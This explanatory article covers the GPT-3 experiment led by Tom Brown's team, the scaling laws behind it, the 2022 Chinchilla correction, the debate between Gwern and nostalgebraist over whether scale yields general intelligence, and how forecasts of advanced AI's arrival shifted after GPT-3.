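# Tom Brown's GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis debate in AI safety

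## The GPT-3 experiment: what Tom Brown's team tested and found

GPT-3 is a language model that the AI company OpenAI described in May 2020. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Its size is usually measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI changed little else about the design. That made it a test case for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that general intelligence will emerge from simple neural networks made large enough and trained on enough varied data. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI have argued over that claim ever since. The experiment had a narrower aim. It tested whether a measured trend in prediction error would hold for another hundredfold increase in size, and whether the larger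 model would gain useful abilities.

Tom Brown, the first author listed on the GPT-3 paper, was an early OpenAI engineer who later co-founded Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and is now its chief compute officer. He began teaching himself about AI in 2014, after friends suggested that machines might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes, according to IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), whose headline wrongly calls him CEO. "Tom Brown's GPT-3" is shorthand for a team's work. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists 31 authors, four of them as equal contributors, and credits Dario Amodei with designing and leading the research. Brown did largely engineering work. He helped build the large models and the system that split them across many processors, and he helped run the pretraining, the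 first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

### The trend before GPT-3

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 2.57, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8%, and at 1.73, about 18%.

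*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), published four months before GPT-3, measured how loss falls as models grow. Brown was a co-author and worked on the code. The team trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes, in each of three quantities: parameters, data and compute (the total number of arithmetic operations). Each power law held as long as neither of the other two quantities limited performance. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a fortyfold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the scaling laws held.

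The version that Brown and colleagues fitted for the GPT-3 models relates loss to compute:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.895, which is a cut of about 10%. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute.

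The formula cannot hold forever, because with unlimited compute it would give a loss of zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the more general form, which adds a constant floor to the shrinking term. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their own trend lines would have to bend at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, but warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

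GPT-3's own compute is easy to derive. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

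6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days

That is roughly a third of the way to the estimated breaking point, and well inside the estimate's margin of error. The run therefore tested the trend in a range where the people who had found it thought it might plausibly fail.

### Three predictions and a 60% guess

In an August 2020 talk, published as *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown* (2020), Brown presented the project as a test of three predictions: loss would keep falling along the curve, larger models would benefit more from examples placed in the prompt, and lower loss would bring better scores on practical tasks.

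The scaling-law work supplied the predictions about loss and about examples. The prediction about task scores was based on weak evidence from GPT-2. GPT-2 had been bad at the tasks, but its scores rose with model size. Brown pointed out that one of the baselines for summarization was three sentences picked at random from the article. Before the run, Brown guessed there was about a 60% chance that the loss curve would continue. The physicists who worked on the scaling laws were more confident.

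The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered for quality. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team sampled the better sources more often, training the models on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

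In 2020, researchers usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the task in the prompt, as an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), or with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). Learning a task this way, with no change to the model's parameters, is called in-context learning. In one test the team invented for it, they inserted random characters between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked the model to return the original.

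### Loss and in-context learning

Brown and colleagues extended the loss curve by two orders of magnitude in compute and saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law, though elsewhere in the paper they allowed that a slight bend might be visible. This is the firmest of the three results. It is based on held-out text and a line through fourteen models, including six very small ones with as few as 100,000 parameters.

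Examples in the prompt helped larger models more, and on some tasks the effect was large. When asked to recover words that had extra characters inserted, GPT-3 got 8% right with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% in the few-shot setting. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, a fill-in-the-blank format with several examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

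The summary plot gives a rougher picture because it averages 42 benchmarks that have little in common, and Brown and colleagues cautioned against treating it as a rigorous measure. Brown called it a weird plot and recalled an earlier version that had mixed translation scores in with the accuracies. On some tasks, examples made little difference. On Winograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to, GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no examples and 88.6% with many.

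It is also unclear how much of this is learning. The model might work out a new task from the examples, or the examples might only prompt it to do a task it had already learned in training. Brown and colleagues left the question open but suspected that the answer varies by task. GPT-3 probably learns from the examples how to unscramble words, but it must have learned to translate French in training.

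### Task scores

The results on practical tasks ran from a large improvement on the previous record to coin-flipping.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | under 10%, the 13-billion-parameter model |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.2% | 60.5%, best fine-tuned model without document search |
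| SAT analogies | 65.2% | 57%, average college applicant |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0, best fine-tuned model |
| RACE-h (high school reading comprehension) | 46.8% | 90.0%, best fine-tuned model |
| ANLI, round 3 (does one statement follow from another?) | 40.2% | about 33%, chance |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | 49.4% | 50%, chance |

Arithmetic attracted particular attention because nobody had trained the model to do it. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only about 25% of four-digit sums and about 10% of five-digit ones. Recall probably doesn't explain its three-digit score, because the team searched the training data for its 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a one, a mistake people make too.

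In another test, about 80 people per model tried to distinguish news articles of about 200 words written by the model from real ones. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% of the time with GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. A follow-up with articles of about 500 words also gave 52% for GPT-3.

GPT-3 did worst on tasks that required comparing two pieces of text, such as WiC and ANLI. The team tried several phrasings of WiC without success, and Brown said he did not know why the model was so bad at this family of tasks. In the paper, the team guessed that the cause was GPT-3's processing of text only from left to right, and that models that use context in both directions may be better at comparison. Brown also thought the architecture was outdated next to T5, a Google model from the same period. If either explanation is right, the low scores resulted from the model's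 design and are weak evidence about the effect of size. The experiment could not test this, because all eight models shared the design. Brown expected such problems to be solvable. He was less hopeful about the model's opacity, its poorly calibrated predictions and the biases it took from its data. He did not expect GPT-4 to fix these and wanted more research on them.

Lower loss brought better scores on most tasks, as predicted. There were some exceptions, which nobody had predicted and nobody could have identified from the loss.

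### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on much of the web may have seen the answers to the tests used to evaluate it. The team tried to prevent this by searching the training text for 13-word sequences that also appeared in the test sets and deleting the matches. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team didn't retrain the model after finding the bug because it would have cost too much.

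Brown's team built a "clean" version of each benchmark by removing every question that overlapped the training text, then scored GPT-3 again. More than half of the questions were suspect in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed. LAMBADA had a good deal of genuine overlap, but its clean score was within half a point of the full one. Scores fell on two other benchmarks. In Winograd, 132 of the 273 questions were in the training data, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean ones. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, its score dropped three points. The team marked both results with an asterisk and omitted five other benchmarks because the training data contained nearly all of them.

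This seems a reasonable fix, but Brown and colleagues acknowledged a weakness: the clean questions might be easier, which would hide the effect of memorization. They thought this unlikely given how many scores stayed about the same. In any case, the problem has very little effect on the loss curve, and it affects the tasks the team created for the experiment less than the public benchmarks.

### What one large run leaves open

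The 175-billion-parameter model was trained only once, so nobody knows how much its scores would have changed with a different random start. Retraining it was too expensive, whether to fix the bug or to measure this variation.

The team also tested no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80.2% across that gap, and the data are consistent with either a steady climb or a sudden jump. The fitted formula gives a fall in loss of only about 12% over the same interval. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". In early 2020, a forecaster could have used the loss curve to predict a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3, but not to predict that the model would succeed at addition and fail at WiC.

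Tom Brown's team varied model size but trained every model on the same 300 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the money would have been better spent on more text.

### The 2022 correction

Brown's team put most of its added compute into making the model larger, following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues. They had written that "big models may be more important than big data," and had calculated that a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model about five times larger and only about twice as much data.

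Two years later a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, redid the calculation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size at which the loss bottomed out. And they fitted a formula to all the runs:

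loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest achievable loss, set by the unpredictability of text itself. The other two terms are the loss added when the model is too small and when it is trained on too little data. All three methods gave nearly the same result, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The best model size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.50, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found a power of 0.73.

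Much of the disagreement stems from the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made to a model during training, which normally shrinks as a run proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model. Partway through a long schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and training data. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

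*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the corrected recipe, about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of its size should be trained on 3.7 to 4.2 trillion tokens, at least twelve times as many. Under the rule of thumb, the compute used for GPT-3 should have gone to a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens.

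The DeepMind team tested the idea directly by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, but that comparison is less controlled because Chinchilla used nearly twice GPT-3's compute. On LAMBADA without examples, Chinchilla scored about one point higher than GPT-3.

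The evidence also has limits. Chinchilla and Gopher are the only matched pair at that scale. The replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partially reconstructed the data and disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported for the fitted formula. These were strikingly narrow, with the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. This dispute is about precision, though, and the equal-growth rule also rests on the two methods that do not use the formula.

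The correction shows that the recipe behind GPT-3 was wrong, but the finding that loss falls predictably with compute still stands. If anything, the correction strengthens the case for scaling, because GPT-3's scores understate what 3.15 × 10²³ operations could achieve in 2020. Parameter count, the number that made GPT-3 famous, also turned out to be a poor measure of scale by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and that developers now often train small models on far more data than the ratio prescribes because small models are cheaper to run.

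## Gwern's essay and the argument over whether scale is enough

The GPT-3 experiment produced abilities that nobody had forecast, even though anyone could extrapolate the loss curve. The best-known attempt to connect loss to abilities is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), in which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that lower loss must eventually bring general intelligence. Gwern wrote the essay soon after the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020 but has kept editing it. Only some of the additions are dated, so a few passages may be newer than they look. One paragraph of the central argument, for example, cites a paper from 2021.

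### From lower loss to intelligence

Gwern had expected diminishing returns from scaling. Other large models, such as Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had seemed to show them, and Gwern thought that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 went well past that size with no visible change in the scaling trend. Gwern concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be affordable and useful.

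A falling loss matters only if better prediction requires something like understanding. To show that it does, Gwern follows a model through training, using rough figures from small networks that predict one character at a time:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every possible character is equally likely |
| about 5 | Match the frequencies of letters and spaces |
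| 3–4 | Spell words and punctuate |
| under 3 | Group words that tend to occur together |
| about 2 | Write some sentences that make sense |
| 1–2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Predict text as well as a person |

As a model learns harder things, its predictions improve by smaller amounts. In one of Gwern's examples, a model must choose between "he" and "she" for someone named Janelle. Guessing at random, instead of always choosing correctly, adds less than 0.02 bits per character to its prediction error. Failing to account for someone's death ten sentences earlier adds far less, by Gwern's estimate under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. The mistakes that remain at this stage involve causality, common sense and people's motives. Gwern infers that a model that predicted every text as well as a person would have to understand what people understand.

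Gwern argues that whether a model memorizes its data or learns a general procedure depends on which takes less space. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, so memorizing is more compact on a small dataset. But no network can store every sum that occurs, openly or implicitly, across the web, so with enough varied data the general procedure becomes the most compact way to predict the text. Gwern thinks the switch can be abrupt. In-context learning would arise in the same way, once the data contain so many slightly different tasks that a general method of picking up tasks takes less space than learning each one.

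Gwern calls the full claim the strong scaling hypothesis: once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to handle all the data. On the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, general intelligence needs a set of the right algorithms, much like the different regions of the brain, and researchers must invent each one before they can scale it. Both versions require a great deal of compute, but they differ over how much researchers still have to invent.

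### Gwern's own doubts

Gwern thought the argument about prediction was logically sound but had never found it convincing. Computer science has other methods that solve AI in principle but would need computers bigger than the universe. Good enough prediction might require more text than exists or a different architecture, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

GPT-3's results changed Gwern's mind, so the case is more empirical than it first appears. The argument about prediction gives a reason to expect intelligence at some level of loss, but not to think that level is within reach. To argue that it is, Gwern relied heavily on the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what still larger models would learn. A note from December 2020 adds that almost no researcher had been willing to name the abilities that models with one, ten or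 a hundred trillion parameters would have or lack.

### The loss did not halve

Gwern's main number for that improvement is wrong. According to the essay, GPT-2 had a loss of about 3.3 and GPT-3 "halved that loss to ~1.73". The first figure is the base-2 logarithm of 10, GPT-2's approximate perplexity (the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict), so it is in bits. The second comes from the formula that Brown's team fitted. That formula extends the work of Kaplan and colleagues, who measure loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. With both models in nats:

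GPT-2: ln(10) ≈ 2.30

GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

fall: 1 − 1.73/2.30 ≈ 25%

The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for model size also gives 2.30 nats for a model of GPT-2's size, which supports the conversion. The 25% is still approximate, because GPT-2's loss was measured on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and GPT-3's on text held out from its own broader training mix. The model-size formula predicts a fall in loss of about 30% for a single test set and unlimited training data.

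The correction helps Gwern's argument. Gwern asked what another 30% cut in loss would bring, with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, if a 50% cut had already brought so much. In consistent units, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was no larger than the one Gwern asked about.

The human benchmark is even less useful. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used averages about 4.2 characters per token. At that rate, GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character, already below the 0.7 that was supposed to mark human-level prediction. GPT-3's test text may have been easier to predict than the text behind the human estimates, which range from 0.6 to 1.3. Either way, GPT-3 plainly lacked much of what people understand, so reaching 0.7 does not show that a model understands as much as people do.

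### The case against

Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, gave one of the fullest replies. Nostalgebraist ran a Tumblr bot on a succession of GPT models and had read tens of thousands of their outputs. A 2020 post, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", criticized how Brown's team had measured the model rather than the model itself. Nostalgebraist made the broader case in "larger language models may disappoint you", a draft from July 2021 published unfinished that November, with notes withdrawing some of its claims.

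Nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling, that it might fall to the true randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of human abilities, but disagreed with scaling enthusiasts about how quickly this would happen. If the important abilities appear only with the last small reductions in loss, reaching them might take a hundred more tenfold increases in compute. The enthusiasts' only evidence for faster progress was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought nobody had properly shown this.

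Part of the problem was prompting. A model that does badly on a prompt may lack the ability, or it may have misread the task. Larger models are better at identifying the task, so their scores can rise even where the underlying ability has not. Experiments by a researcher called janus suggested that this had happened in translation. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it didn't attempt a translation, and the examples mostly showed the task to a model that could already translate.

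Nostalgebraist also compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper. Nostalgebraist wrote that no one knew whether prompting had missed some of GPT-3's abilities or the extra size had added very little. In the November notes, nostalgebraist retracted that, because other researchers had found a better way to draw out the knowledge in GPT models, which made them competitive with BERT models of similar size.

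Gwern agreed that tests understated GPT-3's abilities. For example, the way it split text into tokens hurt its arithmetic, and writing numbers with commas improved its five-digit addition. But hidden ability doesn't settle the dispute about scale, because smaller models might have just as much of it. In 2021, nostalgebraist had the better argument on this point.

After reading many samples, nostalgebraist also objected that larger models seemed to make the same senseless mistakes as small ones, only less often. In one GPT-3 sample, a plot summary of a Harry Potter film has Dumbledore die and then turn up alive in the hospital, before the text turns into a film review. Nostalgebraist expected GPT-4 to make such mistakes too, at a lower rate, and saw no sudden jumps in understanding apart from arithmetic.

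In a comment under the same essay, janus pointed out that a lower error rate can matter a great deal. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake makes the whole attempt fail. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Gradual improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Nostalgebraist had not considered this, and replied that it would apply only when a model's success rate per step was in the right range.

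Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). He thought that human understanding involves searching for a combination of internal models that explains what a person perceives, and doubted that the fixed series of calculations in a Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, was well suited to this. Nostalgebraist had a similar doubt, and described thinking as a game between a "babbler" that proposes ideas and a "critic" that rejects most of them. GPT-3 had only the babbler, and could not take back a bad argument once it had written one.

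Gwern gave architecture much less weight, arguing that the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency and that even the older recurrent networks would probably have worked with enough compute.

Brown and colleagues themselves thought pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits". Their training objective gave every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. Useful assistants might need to pursue goals, which prediction alone doesn't train them to do. GPT-3 wasn't trained on images or interaction with the physical world, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in the fridge. It also needed far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. The team suggested learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), and adding images.

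Gwern's position was closer to this than "scale is enough" implies. Gwern borrowed a comparison from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labeled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Gwern described GPT-3 as "not the whole picture, but a big part".

### How the predictions turned out

Gwern's clearest mistake in 2020 was underestimating how many other organizations would pursue scaling. In the essay, Gwern called it unlikely that many of them would change their research philosophies, let alone start an arms race, and described Google's laboratories as lacking the necessary conviction. On October 26, 2020, Gwern noted that no comparable new model had exceeded even 17 billion parameters. By GPT-3's second anniversary, when Gwern posted *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), several organizations had built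 their own versions of the model, and DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority.

The 2022 post has mistakes too. Gwern expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals rushed to follow. A later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* calls this "the most important wrong prediction". Gwern also expected larger vision models to stop misreading images designed to fool them, a prediction that a 2025 note lists as unproven. The post's suggestion that automated theorem proving might soon advance rapidly has held up very well.

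Nostalgebraist's central forecast was that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning. That forecast failed, as AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. One defense is that the forecast was about making language models larger, while today's systems also learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That gives them something like the missing critic. Nostalgebraist had also accepted that language models might one day be parts of a general intelligence.

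Evidence against the claim that abilities grow smoothly with size appeared sooner. In the November 2021 notes, nostalgebraist cites early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied and often very hard tasks. Its organizers had shown two tasks on which scores rose smoothly with model size and two on which they jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

### What "scale alone" means now

Loss has kept falling since GPT-3. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal measurements going back to GPT-3.5. His view is close to Gwern's. He thinks most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing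 groundbreaking mathematics. The total fall of about 23% is close to the corrected figure for GPT-2 to GPT-3. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's test set is its own code, but it suggests that Gwern was right to expect a great deal from a cut of that size.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the measurements as evidence that pretraining still yields gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But these trends plot loss against time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute, so better algorithms or data could also explain the acceleration.

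*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. Jared Kaplan co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

However, pretraining loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining, including, as Kaplan notes, reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) studied models that anyone can download. Among those trained to reason, he estimated that capability scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose about 52% as fast as scores at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So perhaps half of the progress in this group would have continued without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov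 is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

Developers have done much more than train ever larger networks, which counts against the strong scaling hypothesis in its literal form. The weak version, as Gwern described it, doesn't fit either. Researchers trained large general-purpose networks to predict data, then used reinforcement learning to make them better at reasoning and acting, rather than assembling general AI from separately invented, brain-like modules. Gwern had imagined something similar in 2020, a much larger model trained on many kinds of data and serving as the core of an agent that learns thousands of tasks. The essay now has an editor's note from October 2025, "Roughly, yes," beside the question of whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build such things.

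We may not be able to divide the credit cleanly between scale and better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements do little or even hurt performance in small training runs, but help more as compute grows. Researchers with only small computers might have tried such an algorithm and discarded it.

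## Forecasts: how expected dates for advanced AI moved

Tom Brown says he began to expect human-level AI much sooner before GPT-3 was built. In a public conversation in September 2026, he recalled that research on scaling laws in 2019 had cut his estimate from 50 years to "on the order of under 10 years", according to IANS. On that account, the people who built GPT-3 already expected rapid progress. But Brown was looking back seven years, while explaining how Anthropic came to exist. He sounded less sure in his August 2020 talk, where he made a 60% guess about the loss curve.

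AI researchers call estimates of when advanced AI will arrive "timelines", and usually give them as a probability distribution over years. People most often quote the median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. Records from 2020 and the next few years suggest that GPT-3 changed a few people's timelines a great deal and most people's very little.

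### What people wrote in 2020

One of the largest shifts came from a commenter on *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The commenter went from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. But people who change their minds that much are more likely to report it, so this comment is poor evidence of how much anyone else's forecast moved.

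In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, dated August 18, the machine learning researcher Irpan (2020) revised an earlier forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In 2015, Irpan had estimated a 10% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. Irpan now moved those dates to 2035 and 2045. The reasons included better research tools, better learning from unlabeled data, and a larger role for compute, which Irpan now thought would account for 65% of progress instead of half. GPT-3 prompted the post, but Irpan had changed the dates before people started playing with the model. The GPT-3 paper may still have had some influence, because it came out in May and the public demonstrations that impressed Irpan came in July.

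Andy Jones reacted much more strongly, arguing on LessWrong on July 27 that the world might be in an "overhang", a period when people could already build far more powerful AI but hadn't realized it. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in compute and $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending about $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so any of them could afford a billion-dollar model. Jones also thought compute could be much cheaper than GPT-3's price implied. Jones blamed Nvidia's cloud contracts for raising the cost about tenfold, and pointed to an Nvidia graphics card that sold for a tenth of the price of the chips assumed in the $5 million estimate. Jones therefore considered a model 100 to 1,000 times larger plausible in the very near term, and expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times its size within months.

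The prediction was weakest in assuming that someone would spend the money. Gwern replied that Google and DeepMind had no such model because they didn't believe in scaling. Nine months later, Jones conceded that events had fallen well short of the prediction. Jones had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3 and had assumed that other people were reacting about as strongly, but knew of nobody else who had done the same.

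Irpan's post also inspired a LessWrong thread in which people drew their timelines as probability curves. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, by one of the organizers, combines the 14 forecasts, weighting each by the votes it received. The combined median was June 2047, but the most likely date was November 2033. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100.

The gap between the most likely date and the median comes from the way many participants reasoned. Ethan Perez, for example, gave a 25% chance that AGI would come from scaling and combining existing methods. That was the product of a 3/4 chance of a human-level language model, a 2/3 chance of adding vision, and a 1/2 chance of adding the ability to act. If all three worked, Perez expected AGI around 2029. Otherwise, AGI would need breakthroughs that might come at any time in the next century. Perez's overall median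 was therefore 2046.

This is probably the clearest picture of how GPT-3 affected timelines in this community. An early date became worth taking seriously, but it did not become the main expectation. Every forecast in the thread came after GPT-3, though, so they don't show how much anyone's timeline had changed. The participants also used different definitions of AGI, and the organizer shared the combined dates mostly out of curiosity.

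### Metaculus and the surveys of researchers

Metaculus, a website where people submit and revise forecasts, might have recorded the change as it happened. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on January 18, four months before the GPT-3 paper. The figure for early 2020 is secondhand and doubtful. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reposts a news story that put the forecast at January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, which implies a date around 2051 before GPT-3. But the original story, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, also describes a 25-year shift within a single year, so "2020" may be a mistake for 2022.

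A forum commenter who read the history of one Metaculus AGI question found a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a high of 2047 in October 2021. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten published between those dates, gives a range of 2035 to 2040. These figures may not all refer to the same question, but they suggest that expected dates became later during the year and a half after GPT-3. The big move toward earlier dates came afterward. The Decoder reports that the forecast for a more demanding kind of AGI went from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year, and attributes the change mainly to recent language models. By late 2025 the forecast had moved back to June 2033.

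Surveys of AI researchers show a similar delay. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the combined answer of 352 researchers was about 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey, which recontacted some of the 2016 respondents and obtained 49 matched pairs of answers. That survey's overall date, for a slightly different definition, was 2060. AI Impacts got about 2060 again in 2022, two years after GPT-3. The date didn't move substantially until 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when it fell to 2047.

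The wording of the question affects the forecast even more than the year of the survey does. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for when they would be able to do every task. That gap makes little sense if jobs consist of tasks. Researchers also tend to give later dates when asked how likely the milestone is by a certain year than when asked for the year in which it becomes 50% likely. So a date from any one survey means little by itself. The change from 2022 to 2023 is better evidence because AI Impacts kept the same wording.

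### Forecasts built on scaling laws

These dates were all largely matters of judgment, but two forecasters tried to rely more on calculation. In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden published "Extrapolating GPT-N performance", which plotted the GPT-3 models' benchmark scores against their loss and extended the trends. GPT-3 had scored about as well as the smaller models suggested it would. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and would more likely than not arrive by the time compute had grown 100,000 to a million times. Finnveden did not estimate when anyone would pay for that much compute. The extrapolation also relied on averages over many tasks, which can hide sudden gains on individual tasks, such as GPT-3's in three-digit addition.

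In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Cotra first estimated the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods. Most of the estimates started from how much computation the human brain does, then used scaling laws to work out how much training data a network of that size would need. These estimates depended heavily on how long a model must work at a task before it can learn from the result. That is about a second for predicting the next token, but Cotra also considered tasks lasting years. Another estimate used all the computation done by animal brains over evolution.

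Cotra then projected three trends: how much companies would spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year when:

spending × computation per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ computation needed with 2020 methods

Cotra calculated this date for each estimate of the compute needed and averaged the results, giving more weight to the estimates she found more plausible. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she recalls that the model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. These were close to her overall views at the time.

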